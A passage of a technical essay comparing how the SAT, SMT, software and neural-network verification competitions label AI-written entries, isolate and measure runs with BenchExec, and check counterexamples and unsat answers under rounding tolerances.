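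Wehbe and Bak's entry on Vibecheck in the competition report describes the methods but not how they tested the code, and refers readers to a blog post by Bak for the development process. The competition is therefore a useful test of the tool. Vibecheck returned 1,947 unsat answers and 1,161 sat answers in the regular track, and the organisers judged none of them wrong. Eight other tools had at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample, including α,β-CROWN, which had one. Vibecheck's record is good but doesn't guarantee that its answers were all correct, since wrong unsat answers can go unnoticed.

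In the Main Track, correctness is a weak reason for the SAT Competition's separation, because every solver has to supply a proof or a solution that a separate program can check, and a wrong proof leads to disqualification no matter who wrote the solver. The separation makes more sense as a way to protect credit for human developers, like the ban on portfolios. Correctness is a stronger reason in VNN-COMP, where nobody checks a proof of an unsat answer and few people may have read the code closely. But hand-written verifiers have bugs too, and better checks on the answers would catch errors in both kinds of verifier.

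A separate category also needs a clear definition. The SAT Competition's track descriptions do not specify how much of a solver an AI must have written, and a solver with one AI-written heuristic is very different from Vibecheck. The organisers rely on entrants to flag their own solvers. The label "AI-tuned" would be especially hard to apply in VNN-COMP, where a team could ask an AI agent to find settings for each of 24 benchmarks and submit an otherwise conventional verifier.

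SV-COMP asks for the label "ai" when a tool uses a large language model or another sophisticated kind of AI. That wording seems to cover a verifier that calls a model while it runs, but it is less clear whether it covers one whose code a model wrote. SMT-COMP's 2026 rules do not mention AI at all. Wehbe and Bak volunteered how they used AI, but another team might not, so VNN-COMP could take the modest step of asking every team and printing the answers beside the results.

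### What entrants hand over

A result is more useful if other people can repeat it, which depends on what the entrants must publish.

| Competition | What an entrant supplies | What others can repeat |
|---|---|---|
| SAT Competition | Source code, licensed for research, and a short system description | Rebuild the solver, inspect it and run it again |
| SMT-COMP | An executable on Zenodo, free to use for academic evaluation; derived solvers also need source code | Run the same executable again, and compare a derived solver with its base |
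| SV-COMP | A Zenodo archive with the tool, its libraries, a small test and a licence that lets anybody evaluate it | Run the same tool again and compare its output with the archived results |
| VNN-COMP | A code repository, the identifier of a version (a git commit) and installation scripts | Reinstall the tool, if the repository, its dependencies and any licences are still available |

Zenodo is a public research archive that gives each upload a permanent identifier. SV-COMP also stores its tasks, witnesses and results there, and keeps the log files of its validation track in a separate archive. Archiving lets SV-COMP reuse older tools. Of the 74 verifiers evaluated in 2026, 29 were older tools whose developers had not registered them that year. The organisers could also use the 2025 versions of several validators to check witnesses in a format that they had otherwise dropped. However,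 an archived executable does not show how a tool works, and SV-COMP even counts source files among the unnecessary data that an archive should not hold in large amounts. The SAT Competition's requirement to publish source code is better for studying or improving a solver.

VNN-COMP's arrangement is convenient for developers, who update their repository and name the version to run. A git commit identifies the code exactly, but it doesn't preserve the libraries the installation script downloads, and a repository can disappear. The reports also rely on teams to state the right commit. α,β-CROWN's 2026 entry links to a competition repository without naming a commit.

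Licences are a bigger obstacle. According to their developers, the first seven tools in the 2026 ranking all involve commercial or closed software. Gurobi is listed for α,β-CROWN (for certain benchmarks), Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright; NNV and CORA need MATLAB; and PyRAT is closed source but has a free licence for academic research. The organisers' summary leaves the licence column blank for Vibecheck and Bright. The highest-placed tool that its developers call fully open source is n2v, in eighth place, which uses the open-source solver HiGHS for optimisation. VNN-COMP lets the installation script obtain whatever licence a tool needs, so the organisers can run everything. An outsider without access to Gurobi and MATLAB cannot repeat most of the top results in full.

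VNN-COMP has started to borrow from SV-COMP by letting teams publish short papers about their entries, which it has done since 2025. The guidelines from VNN-COMP (2026) ask each team whether it used default settings or configured the tool for the competition, and for a summary of the settings in each benchmark category. The paper is optional, and an archive on Zenodo is "optional, but recommended". Wooding announced that papers were due on 15 May and final versions on 29 May, a month before the tool deadline, so a paper may describe settings that the team later replaced. SV-COMP collects its papers after publishing the results, and VNN-COMP could do the same if the proceedings can wait. Otherwise the organisers could archive the configuration files they ran, along with each tool whose licence permits it.

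## Running the tools under equal, measured resources

After teams submit their tools, the organisers run each tool on hundreds or thousands of instances, and every run should get the same computing resources. Wall-clock time is the time between the start and end of a run. CPU time is the total time all processor cores spend on the run, so a program that keeps four cores busy for ten seconds uses ten seconds of wall-clock time and 40 seconds of CPU time. Memory needs a limit too, because otherwise a tool gets whatever is free on the machine at that moment.

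*Reliable Benchmarking* (Wendler, Beyer and Löwe, 2026) reports that the SAT Competition, SMT-COMP and SV-COMP all use BenchExec, an open-source program from LMU Munich. Its developers designed it to avoid the measurement errors that simpler methods produce. VNN-COMP instead uses rented cloud machines and its own scripts.

### What simple measurements miss

Many solvers start other programs, called child processes, while they run. A software verifier may, for example, send formulas to an SMT solver that runs as a child process. These competitions run on Linux, whose *time* command reports a program's CPU time. It counts a child process only if the child has finished and the main program has waited for it, but verifiers often stop their SMT solver at the end without waiting. If the verifier itself used ten seconds and the SMT solver 90, the command would report ten. *Reliable benchmarking*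 (Beyer, Löwe and Wendler, 2017) reports that this happened with a portfolio verifier at SV-COMP 2013. The organisers noticed only by chance that the verifier's measured times were much too low, and it had to be patched and run again.

The usual command for setting limits, *ulimit*, applies them to each process separately, so a tool with four processes and a memory limit of 1 GB can use 4 GB. Stopping a tool may also leave its child processes running, which can slow down the next run. Beyer and colleagues do not say how large these errors are, and their size depends on how a tool divides up its work.

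They measured what happens when several runs share a machine. They ran the software verifier CPAchecker on 4,011 C programs, using a machine with two eight-core CPUs, and added up the CPU time for the 2,414 programs it could solve.

| Change in the set-up | CPU time before | CPU time after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two runs share one physical core instead of having one each | 16 hours | 25 hours | 53% |
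| Eight runs on one CPU instead of one run | 16 hours | 20 hours | 22% |
| The same, with Turbo Boost on | 13 hours | 18 hours | 39% |
| Eight runs on each CPU instead of on only one | 20 hours | 22 hours | 14% |
| Runs use the memory of the other CPU | 23 hours | 24 hours | 6.8% |

The hours are rounded, so the percentages do not match them exactly. The largest loss comes from hyper-threading, which presents one physical core to the operating system as two virtual cores. Turbo Boost makes a CPU faster when few of its cores are busy, so the speed of a run depends on how many other runs share the CPU. The developers never found the cause of the 14% loss from a busy second CPU, and the loss did not occur on two machines with AMD processors. They warn that the figures hold only for this verifier on this machine.

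Still, a slowdown of this size can push a tool past the time limit, so that it loses the instance. A program that takes CPAchecker 800 seconds on an idle machine would take 976 seconds with a 22% slowdown, over SV-COMP's limit of 900.

### How BenchExec runs a tool

BenchExec relies on features of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. According to Beyer and colleagues, a run goes through these steps:

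1. BenchExec reads the layout of the machine and divides up its cores and memory. Parallel runs get different CPUs if possible, or at least different physical cores, along with memory that belongs to their own CPU. If the machine is too small for this, BenchExec warns the user.
2. It creates a new control group, a set of processes that the kernel manages as a unit, and starts the tool inside it. Every child process automatically joins the same group, and file permissions stop it from leaving.
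3. It gives the group its own namespaces, which determine what a process can see. The tool sees only its own processes and has no connection to the outside network.
4. It lays a temporary, writable layer over the machine's files. The tool can read the existing files and appears to change them, but everything it writes goes into the temporary layer.
5. While the tool runs, the kernel adds up the CPU time and memory of the whole group and counts memory that several processes share only once. The kernel enforces the memory limit. BenchExec checks the CPU time at short intervals and enforces that limit itself.
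6. When the tool finishes or breaks a limit, BenchExec freezes the whole group, sends every process the signal to stop and then unfreezes them. No process has a chance to start another one in between.

These precautions respond to real cases. Wendler and colleagues show part of an SV-COMP verifier's start script, which cleaned up by stopping every program named z3, minisat or yices. With several runs on one machine, this could have stopped a competing tool's solvers. Another tool took ten seconds longer to start on some machines because of files it had left in the user's home directory, and its developers did not know this.

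In 2017, Beyer and colleagues advised against keeping temporary files in memory, because BenchExec neither counted nor limited that memory. BenchExec now keeps them in memory by default and counts them towards the memory limit, so a tool that writes large files has less memory left for its computation. SMT-COMP uses this arrangement, and its rules also forbid solvers from reading files from an earlier run.

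### The limits in 2026

| Competition | Time per instance | Memory | Processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SV-COMP | 15 minutes of CPU time | 15 GB | 4 processing units |
| SMT-COMP | 20 minutes of wall-clock time | about 30 GB | one processor with 4 cores |
| SAT Competition, Main Track | 5,000 seconds | 32 GB | 8 runs at once on a node with 76 cores |
| SAT Competition, Parallel Track | 1,000 seconds of wall-clock time | 256 GB | 64 virtual cores |
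| VNN-COMP | chosen by the proposer of the benchmark | all the memory of the chosen machine | the whole machine, with a GPU if the team wants one |

SV-COMP and SMT-COMP run on the same cluster of 168 machines at LMU Munich, but SV-COMP limits CPU time while SMT-COMP's main limit is on wall-clock time. A software verifier that keeps four processing units fully busy reaches SV-COMP's 15-minute limit after three minutes and 45 seconds. An SMT solver may keep four cores busy for the full 20 minutes, using 80 minutes of CPU time. To compensate, Winterer and colleagues also compute a sequential score, which counts only answers found within 20 minutes of CPU time.

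Identical machines also help when some become unavailable. Beyer and Strejček report that a failed network switch took out about a third of the cluster during SV-COMP's 2026 evaluation. The organisers could continue on the remaining machines without giving any tool different hardware.

The SAT Competition's eight parallel runs use few of the 76 cores, which should limit interference between them. In the CPAchecker experiment, CPU time rose linearly with the number of runs on a CPU, and the fitted line gives an increase of about 9% for four runs, compared with 22% for eight. The effect on the SAT Competition's hardware may differ, but it shouldn't systematically favour any solver unless some generate much more memory traffic than others.

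### Why BenchExec doesn't settle the matter for GPUs

Beyer and colleagues restricted BenchExec to tools that compute only on the CPU. They explain that GPUs differ from one another much more than CPUs do and lack a common interface that works across hardware. They listed GPU support as possible future work. Nine years later, Wendler and colleagues still list CPU time, wall-clock time and memory as BenchExec's resource limits. As documented, BenchExec neither limits nor measures a tool's GPU use.

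BenchExec could still stop a GPU tool after a fixed wall-clock time, but a CPU time limit would do little to restrict the tool's GPU use. Suppose a neural network verifier does most of its work on the GPU and keeps one CPU core busy only a tenth of the time. If its only limit were 15 minutes of CPU time, it could use the GPU for two and a half hours.

### Equal price or equal hardware

VNN-COMP limits wall-clock time and lets each team choose its machine. The organisers decided on Amazon's cloud after comparing several options, according to the *VNN-COMP 2021 Report* (2021). Ladner and colleagues list three machines of equal cost for 2026:

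| Machine | Virtual cores | Memory | GPU | Tools that chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | V100 with 16 GB | 0 |
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 GB | none | 3 |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 GB | A10G with 24 GB | 10 |

The p3 machine has a quarter of the g5's virtual cores, about half its memory and a GPU with less memory, so it is unsurprising that no team chose it. That left a choice between the g5, with its GPU, and a machine with twice as many virtual cores. Each tool ran on one type of machine throughout, so teams had to compromise if their methods for small networks suited the CPU and their methods for large networks suited the GPU.

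Equal price is a sensible standard for a user who has a fixed budget and doesn't care which kind of chip is used. It also lets the organisers rank very different tools together. If they ran every tool on the g5 machine, nnenum would have half as many virtual cores and a GPU it cannot use. Most of the leading tools would lack the hardware they were built for if they all ran on the m5 machine instead.

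The drawback is that the comparison then depends on Amazon's prices. Suppose a GPU tool needs 60 seconds for an instance and a CPU tool needs 100, on machines that both cost three dollars an hour. The GPU tool's answer costs 5 cents and the CPU tool's about 8.3 cents. If the price of the GPU machine doubled, the GPU tool's answer would cost 10 cents, more than the CPU tool's, although neither program had changed. With a timeout of 80 seconds, the competition would still credit only the GPU tool, because the CPU tool would not finish in time.

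When all tools run on the same hardware, differences in their results come only from the tools and their settings. The SAT Competition's Parallel Track runs every solver on the same type of Amazon machine. This works well because the machine has no GPU and all the solvers are written for CPUs. In VNN-COMP, some tools use GPUs and others run only on CPUs, so any single machine would favour one group.

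Equal price therefore seems the better choice for VNN-COMP, but the organisers could check how much the choice of machine affects the results. SuperSimple, the baseline tool, can use either a CPU or a GPU, and its developer picked the CPU machine. One extra run on the GPU machine would show how much the tool gains or loses by that choice. The hardware can also affect the answers, because the same network and input may give slightly different outputs on different machines.

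### What VNN-COMP's platform isolates

Each team supplies an installation script and two scripts that the platform calls for each instance. The preparation script can do tasks such as converting the network into the tool's own format. The run script then starts the tool on the network and the specification, with the timeout set by the benchmark's proposer.

According to VNN-COMP's notes on the code of its 2022 pipeline, a website started and shut down Amazon machines and controlled them remotely through shell scripts. The notes call the process "a bit convoluted and sometimes hectic" and list a Docker environment among the planned improvements. Docker packages programs with the libraries they need and runs them in containers, separate from the rest of the machine.

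The organisers published their platform in 2026, so anyone can now install it on their own server, where it runs inside a Docker container and goes through the same steps as on Amazon's machines. Ladner and colleagues explain that running all the submissions on Amazon had become expensive. The timeouts in both tracks add up to 147.5 hours, so evaluating 13 tools once could cost up to about 5,800 dollars at three dollars an hour, not counting the teams' test runs. The organisers also expect the new platform to make it easier to leave Amazon altogether.

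Docker uses the same kernel features as BenchExec, but if all the instances of a benchmark run in one container instead of one each, the files and processes left by one instance are still there when the next one starts. Ladner and colleagues do not specify whether each instance gets a fresh container. Their printed rules limit the time per instance but set no memory limit and do not cover leftover files, background processes or network access.

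At least one tool in the 2026 competition, SobolBox, stores its sample points and computed output bounds to save work "across runs", as its developer puts it. SMT-COMP would not allow this, and BenchExec's temporary layer would prevent it, but VNN-COMP has no printed rule against it. Storing the sample points does no harm, since they are the same every time. But if output bounds are stored and two instances share a network and a set of inputs, the second can benefit from time spent on the first, and its result then depends on the order of the runs. SobolBox finished twelfth, so the effect on the 2026 ranking was probably small, but a stronger tool could do the same.

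VNN-COMP may be able to combine the two systems. Wendler and colleagues recommend running BenchExec inside Podman, a container system similar to Docker, for benchmarking software in containers. If VNN-COMP wrapped each run script in BenchExec, every instance would start with clean files, no process would outlive its run, and the organisers would get reliable figures for CPU time and memory. They would still need to check separately that the GPU is free before the next instance starts.

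### Startup overhead

A neural network verifier has to load its libraries, and often acquire a GPU, before it can start on the problem. The organisers estimate this startup overhead by adding instances with trivial networks and taking each tool's shortest time over all instances. They use this estimate only to adjust the timeouts, since a fast answer earns no more points than a slow one.

Adding a tool's startup overhead to the timeout matters most when the timeout is short. Each instance in the safeNLP benchmark has a timeout of 20 seconds, so a tool that needs six seconds to start has 14 seconds left, 30% less than the proposers intended. If an instance then takes 15 seconds to solve, the tool times out. If the organisers add the overhead, the tool has 26 seconds in total and solves the instance. Six seconds is only about 5% of the 116-second timeout on ACAS Xu, and it hardly matters when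 the timeout is 1,000 seconds.

Taking the shortest time is a cautious way to estimate the overhead. If a tool usually starts in six seconds but sometimes takes nine, it gets only six extra seconds, so on a slow start it has 17 seconds for a 20-second instance. The method also guards against cheating, because a tool that paused on purpose to seem slow to start would have to pause on every instance. A single fast run would lower the estimate, and pausing every time would use up all the extra time.

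Running a tool on a trivial network doesn't measure how long the tool takes to load a large one. The 138 million parameters of the VGGNet16 benchmark take up about 550 MB at four bytes each, and the tool must read and convert them and usually copy them to the GPU. Tools written in JAX, such as Bright and Agate, also have to compile code for each new network. All of this counts toward the tool's time, which seems acceptable because a user would have to wait for it too, and VGGNet16 allows an average of 20 minutes per instance. It would be more of a concern in a benchmark that combined large networks with short timeouts.

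### Batch mode

Adjusting the timeouts makes the comparison fairer, but the tools still have to restart for every instance. At six seconds each, startup takes a tool 1.8 hours over the 1,080 instances of safeNLP and 5.6 hours over the 3,373 instances of the regular track. The organisers rent the machine, so they pay for those hours.

In the proposed batch mode, a tool would start once and then work through many instances. This is also closer to how researchers use neural network verifiers. Kaulen's test run for the Challenging Certified Training benchmark covered 60,000 properties. If a tool had six seconds of startup overhead, restarting it for each property would add 100 hours, so anyone checking that many would try to keep the tool running.

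The effect of batch mode would depend on how many instances the tool receives at once. If it received the whole list, a GPU tool could bound many instances together, which would help most on tiny networks like those in safeNLP. It could also leave hard instances until later. Separate timeouts for each instance would then make little sense, so the organisers would have to set one time budget for the whole benchmark. That would reward good planning as well as good verification, and the results would be hard to compare with those of earlier years.

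A more cautious design would follow SMT-COMP's Incremental Track, where each solver stays running while a program called the trace executor sends it queries and records how long each answer takes. The executor waits for each answer before sending the next query, so the solver can't look ahead. VNN-COMP could hand out its instances in the same way, which would avoid repeated startup and keep a time limit for each instance. Tools couldn't process many instances together on the GPU, but the results would stay closer to the current ones.

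Either version gives up the clean start that BenchExec provides for every run. A tool could carry over results from one instance to the next, as SobolBox does now, or gradually fill the GPU's memory until later instances fail. A crash would be worse, because a tool that crashed on instance 300 of safeNLP would lose the remaining 780 unless the platform restarted it. If it did, the organisers would have to decide whether the restart time counts against the tool.

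## Checking reported counterexamples

After the runs, the organisers must decide which of thousands of answers to believe. Sat answers are easier to check than unsat answers, but rounding has complicated the check in VNN-COMP, and the organisers have changed its details several times.

### How the older competitions check a solution

A SAT solver that answers sat must also print a satisfying assignment, and the organisers check every one. According to SAT Competition, the assignment is a list of literals (variables or their negations) that must not contradict itself and must include at least one literal from every clause. For the formula (a or not b) and (b or c), the list "a, c" is enough even though it leaves b unassigned, because a satisfies the first clause and c the second. The checker reads the formula once, looking for a listed literal in each clause, and does no rounding.

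In SMT-COMP, the solution is called a model, and it must define every symbol that the formula declares. Solvers in the main track print only sat or unsat. In the separate Model-Validation Track, they must also print the model, and a program called Dolmen evaluates the formula with it. Winterer and colleagues list three verdicts. VALID earns a point, INVALID counts as an error, and UNKNOWN, which covers missing and malformed models, earns no point but carries no penalty. The rules are slightly inconsistent about models that omit a symbol, which one passage counts as errors and another as UNKNOWN.

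The organisers expect to allow about 15 minutes for each check. Some models are hard to write down because a formula such as x² = 2 has no rational solution. The organisers treat the divisions with nonlinear arithmetic, arrays and datatypes as experimental and have proposed extra syntax for their models. The track has no division for floating-point formulas.

SV-COMP has the hardest check of the three. A verifier that finds a bug writes a violation witness, which describes a path through the program to the error. The verifier gets its point only if a validator confirms the witness within 1.5 minutes of CPU time, a tenth of the verifier's own limit. A witness may leave some of the program's inputs open, so the validator has to search for values that work. The short limit therefore favors precise witnesses, but a verifier gets no point for a real bug if no validator can reproduce it in time.

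A counterexample for a neural network gives a value for every input, so the checker doesn't need to search. It runs the network once and compares the outputs with the specification. Rounding in that run makes the check less reliable.

### When solvers disagree without evidence

Solvers in SMT-COMP's main track don't print models, so the organisers need another way to handle contradictory answers. If they know the correct answer to an instance, they compare each solver's answer with it. If they don't, they count any sat or unsat answer as correct unless two sound solvers (those with no errors on known instances) disagree. In that case they remove the instance before computing scores and report the disagreement separately.

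Removing the instance avoids blaming a solver without proof, but the solver with the right answer loses its point and the one with the wrong answer is not given an error. The rule applies only when the solvers that disagree are otherwise sound. If solver A has no errors, solver B has one, and they disagree on an instance of unknown status, the instance stays and both answers count as correct. This rarely affects the ranking, because SMT-COMP compares errors before solved instances, so B is already behind A.

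VNN-COMP had the same problem in 2021, when tools did not have to print counterexamples. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) describes two ways the organisers considered to settle disagreements between tools. One was a majority vote. The other, odd-one-out, counts an answer as wrong only if a single tool disagrees with all the others. If several tools share the minority answer, or if only two tools finished and they disagree, the instance is ignored. The organisers used odd-one-out for the published category scores.

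Suppose five tools finish an instance, three with unsat and two with sat. A majority vote counts the two sat answers as wrong, while odd-one-out ignores the instance. If only one tool answers sat, both methods count that answer as wrong, even if the tool found a real counterexample that the other four missed. A competition should reward that tool most. Voting is also unreliable when several verifiers use similar methods or share code, because they can have the same bug.

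With one way of measuring startup overhead, the verifiers OVAL and ERAN scored 582.0 and 581.1 points, and the treatment of wrong answers could reverse their order. The organisers awarded both third place. They acknowledged that the outvoted tool might have been right and suggested requiring counterexamples in later editions.

SMT-COMP still uses a vote in one track, the Unsat-Core Track. A solver returns a subset of the formula's statements that should contradict each other, and other solvers vote on whether they do. Only solvers without an error in the same division of the main track may vote, which makes the result more trustworthy than a vote among all entrants.

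### The burden of proof since 2022

Since 2022, when tools disagree, VNN-COMP has required the tool that answers sat to prove its answer. Müller and colleagues count that answer as correct exactly if the tool produces a valid counterexample. This is sensible because a sat answer is far easier to prove than an unsat answer.

Checking counterexamples worked well in its first year. The counterexample files showed that CGDTest, a tool from the University of Waterloo, often answered unsat on instances for which other tools had found counterexamples. The organisers counted 41 wrong results for it. Removing disputed instances, as SMT-COMP does, would have hidden many of these errors and taken away the points other tools earned on those instances.

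Under this rule, the organisers penalised α,β-CROWN for one correct answer in 2022 because the competition version of its code had not saved the counterexample. Agate had many more failures in 2026. Its developer, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug in its counterexample processing produced invalid counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues count 955 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for Agate, which finished last with zero points.

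SMT-COMP would treat a missing model as UNKNOWN, with no penalty, which seems the better choice for missing counterexample files. A sat answer without a counterexample is useless to the network's owner, but a score of zero already gives developers a good reason to fix the problem. A complete counterexample that fails the check is more serious because the owner might act on it.

Counterexample files were supposed to contain both the input and the network's output, but in 2023 some tools left the output out or gave one that differed from the organisers' calculation. The rules did not cover this case. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, by Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023), reports that the organisers ignored all outputs in the files and recomputed them from the inputs with ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for running networks. They also published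 an alternative ranking that penalised missing or incorrect outputs. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, by Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), describes the same procedure for the following year.

Ignoring the reported outputs is reasonable, because the specification concerns whether a bad input exists, regardless of the tool's arithmetic. But the verdict then depends on the organisers' own run of the network, which also has rounding errors.

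### Two sets of results in 2025

While preparing the 2025 report, the organisers found inputs that violated the property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues explain that rounding differences between hardware can change the outputs, so an input that violates the property when the tool runs may not violate it when the organisers check it. The organisers had not noticed this problem in earlier editions.

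In November, four months after the competition, Wu (2025) told participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that the report would contain two sets of results. One accepts a counterexample only if it violates the property exactly in the organisers' environment, and the other allows a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The official ranking is based on the results without tolerance.

| Tool | Score, no tolerance | Score, tolerance 10⁻⁶ | Additional wrong answers with the tolerance |
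|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 18 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 382 |

NNV and nnenum swap fifth and sixth place, and the rest of the ranking stays the same. NNV loses 99 points because the tolerance turns 19 of its unsat answers into errors. The scores of α,β-CROWN and nnenum rise although their answers do not change, because each benchmark score is relative to the best tool.

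The number of wrong answers rises by 433, from 62 to 495, and the tools' combined number of correct unsat answers falls by the same amount. The counterexamples that refuted those 433 answers must have failed the exact check and passed the tolerant one. But every tool's number of sat answers stays the same, so the organisers seem to have counted these counterexamples as solved in both sets of results.

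If so, the official results credited contradictory answers on at least 382 instances, since SobolBox gives one answer per instance. SobolBox's method is unsound, so many of its answers on those instances were probably wrong. Some of the other 51 answers may have been correct proofs, so this doesn't make 10⁻⁶ the right tolerance.

### The 2026 rule

Previous editions allowed a counterexample to violate the specification's constraints by a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that they dropped this rule because it changes the property being checked. In the toy example from the beginning, the cat's lead can fall to 0.3 − 2ε. With ε = 0.14995 it never drops below 0.0001, so the correct answer is unsat. If the checker lets each pixel exceed its range by 0.0001, a tool can submit the image (0.54995, 0.55005), where "dog" scores 1.1 and "cat" only 1.0999. This image is a counterexample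 to a slightly different property, so it doesn't contradict a tool that has proved the original one.

In 2026, the organisers checked each counterexample in three steps:

1. They compared the input with the original input constraints, with no tolerance.
2. They ran the network on this input with ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, ONNX 1.21.0 and Python 3.12, on the CPU of the machine type the team had chosen.
3. They compared the recomputed outputs with the original output constraints.

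| Input | Recomputed output | Result for the sat answer | Effect on other tools' unsat answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| within the constraints | meets the constraints exactly | full points | they count as wrong |
| within the constraints | misses them by at most 10⁻⁴ | full points | none |
| within the constraints | misses them by more than 10⁻⁴ | wrong | none |
| outside the constraints | any | wrong | none |

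The exact check on the input can reject a counterexample that is correct for practical purposes. With ε = 0.2, the toy image has the counterexample (0.5, 0.6), and 0.6 is the highest permitted value for the second pixel. Many tools store numbers in 32 bits, and the closest 32-bit number to 0.6 is about 0.60000002. A tool that writes out this stored value in full submits an input outside the range. It should round inwards, to about 0.59999996, which still gives "dog" a score of almost 1.1 against 1.0 for "cat".

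Attacks often push inputs to the edge of the permitted range, so this problem may account for some of the near misses in 2025. It may also have contributed to the jump in NeuralSAT's wrong answers in 2026, but the benchmarks changed as well, and the totals don't show how much each contributed.

### One borderline instance under three rules

Suppose a counterexample must give "dog" at least as high a score as "cat". Tool A finds an input within the constraints for which "dog" leads by 0.00001 on its GPU, so it answers sat. Tool B answers unsat. When the organisers run the network on A's input, "dog" trails by 0.00003.

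| Rule | Is A's counterexample valid? | A (sat) | B (unsat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, if the tolerance was at least 0.00003 | yes | full points | wrong |
| 2022, if the tolerance was smaller | no | wrong | full points |
| 2025, no tolerance | no | wrong | full points |
| 2025, tolerance 10⁻⁶ | no | wrong | full points |
| 2026 | only within the tolerance | full points | full points |

The 2022 rules, as Müller and colleagues print them, require a valid counterexample but do not state the tolerance on which both tools' results depend. In 2025 the margin falls short of the requirement by 30 times the tolerance of 0.000001, so both sets of results reject the counterexample. The table follows the printed rule, although the unchanged sat counts suggest that the organisers were more lenient with some near misses. In 2026 the margin is within 0.0001 of the requirement, and both tools receive full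 points even though their answers contradict each other.

If a third tool submits a better input, such as one for which the organisers compute a margin of 0.00002, B's answer is counted as wrong. A would still get full points.

### Is the compromise a good one?

Ladner and colleagues defend their rule as a compromise. Under it, the tolerance can no longer enlarge the set of permitted inputs or turn an unsat instance into a confirmed sat one, and small arithmetic differences no longer lead to penalties.

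The protection for unsat answers makes sense because, under the earlier approach, a correct proof could count as wrong if another tool found an input that satisfied only the relaxed constraints. This would discourage careful verification.

The case for giving full points to near misses is weaker. With ε = 0.14996 in the toy example, "cat" always outscores "dog" by at least 0.00008, so the correct answer is unsat. But a tool can submit the image (0.55004, 0.54996), where "cat" scores 1.10008 and "dog" scores 1.1. The 0.00008 gap is within the tolerance, so the tool earns full points for a wrong answer. Searching for such an input is much easier than proving the property.

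The tolerance is also fixed regardless of the scale of the network's outputs. Dividing both scores in the toy network by 1,000 never changes the label. But with ε = 0.11, it reduces the cat's smallest lead from 0.08, well above the tolerance, to 0.00008, and a tool can again earn full points for answering sat. A tolerance relative to the size of the outputs would be fairer, though the organisers would have to define that size for each specification.

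A simpler remedy would be to give near misses no points and no penalty, as SMT-COMP does for an UNKNOWN model. Tool A would then get zero and tool B ten. The organisers publish the exact versions of the software they use, so A can run the same check before it answers, in case rounding in their run would hide a real counterexample. If the input fails the check, A can look for one with a larger margin or continue with the proof. A would still lose its points if every real counterexample were very close to the boundary, but this seems a smaller problem than rewarding wrong answers.

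Removing the instance for all tools, as SMT-COMP does, would be worse. A tool that could not prove a property could submit an almost valid counterexample to get the instance removed, and its rivals would lose the points for their proofs.

Two smaller changes would help in any case. Ladner and colleagues give one sat count for each tool, and separate counts of exact counterexamples and near misses would show whether near misses are common enough to matter. The organisers could also run every check on the same CPU, because the 2026 tools ran on two machine types and the same input could in principle pass for one team and fail for another.

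### What a rigorous check would cost

An interval check would settle most borderline cases. It replaces each number in the calculation with a lower and an upper limit, and after every step it rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, so the exact result always lies between them. If the limits on the dog's margin are −0.000031 and −0.000029, A's input is not a counterexample in exact arithmetic. If both limits are positive, it is one. If the limits have opposite signs, such as −0.00004 and 0.00002, the checker has to repeat the calculation with more digits.

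Bak and colleagues' report gives a rough idea of how much slower rounding-safe 64-bit arithmetic can be. ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich, used 64-bit arithmetic, which can be up to 16 times slower than 32-bit arithmetic on some GPUs. Its rounding-safe arithmetic also performed four times as many operations, so it could be up to 64 times slower. This is a serious handicap for a verifier that computes bounds for thousands of pieces of a problem, but it matters much less for a checker, which runs the network only once per counterexample.

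The 2026 tools gave 11,178 sat answers in the regular track. If an ordinary run took half a second, a check 64 times slower would take 32 seconds per answer, or about 99 hours in total. At three dollars an hour, that is roughly 300 dollars, about a twentieth of what running the tools could cost. Half a second is probably too high an average, since most networks are small. The organisers could also use the slow check only for answers close to the boundary, which would take about four and a half hours for 500 answers.

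Deep networks are the main technical difficulty, because the interval can widen in every layer. Suppose it is 10⁻¹⁴ wide after the first calculations and grows tenfold in each layer. After eight layers its width is 10⁻⁶, which is narrow enough to decide a margin of −0.00003. After 16 layers its width is 100, and the result is useless. The checker would then need many more digits and would run much more slowly, because ordinary processors have no fast hardware for such long numbers.

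For networks with only ReLU and linear layers, the checker could compute the exact result, because these layers use only addition, multiplication and comparison. However, the numbers get longer in each layer. A 32-bit number has 24 significant binary digits, and each multiplication by a weight can add another 24, so eight layers can produce more than 200 digits. Sigmoid and sine functions, which occur in the power-grid benchmark, generally have no exact finite result, so the checker can only use intervals there.

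Writing the checker would probably take more effort than running it. It would need a rounding-safe version of every operation in the benchmarks, including max pooling and softmax, and each would need careful testing because an error in the checker would affect every team. Starting with the ReLU networks would keep the job manageable.

A rigorous check would be the right test for the unsat answers of verifiers that reason in exact arithmetic, but it wouldn't show how the network behaves for its owner, who runs a program that rounds. A's input did make the dog win on A's GPU, and an owner with the same GPU might want to know about it even if the exact margin is negative. The organisers could report such inputs separately, without using them to decide whether an unsat answer is wrong.

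## Checking claims that no counterexample exists

An unsat answer is hard to check unless the solver also outputs evidence that no solution exists. The SAT Competition requires this evidence in its Main Track and SV-COMP asks for it on some properties, while SMT-COMP and VNN-COMP give points for the answer alone.

### Replaying a SAT solver's proof

Consider a formula with two variables and four clauses:

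- a or b
- a or not b
- not a or b
- not a or not b

Each of the four possible assignments breaks one clause, so the formula is unsat. A SAT solver's proof lists new clauses, each justified by the earlier ones, until it reaches a contradiction. Here two lines are enough:

1. *a*: The checker supposes that a is false. The first clause then forces b to be true and the second forces b to be false, so a must be true.
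2. *Contradiction*: Since a is true, the third clause forces b to be true and the fourth forces b to be false.

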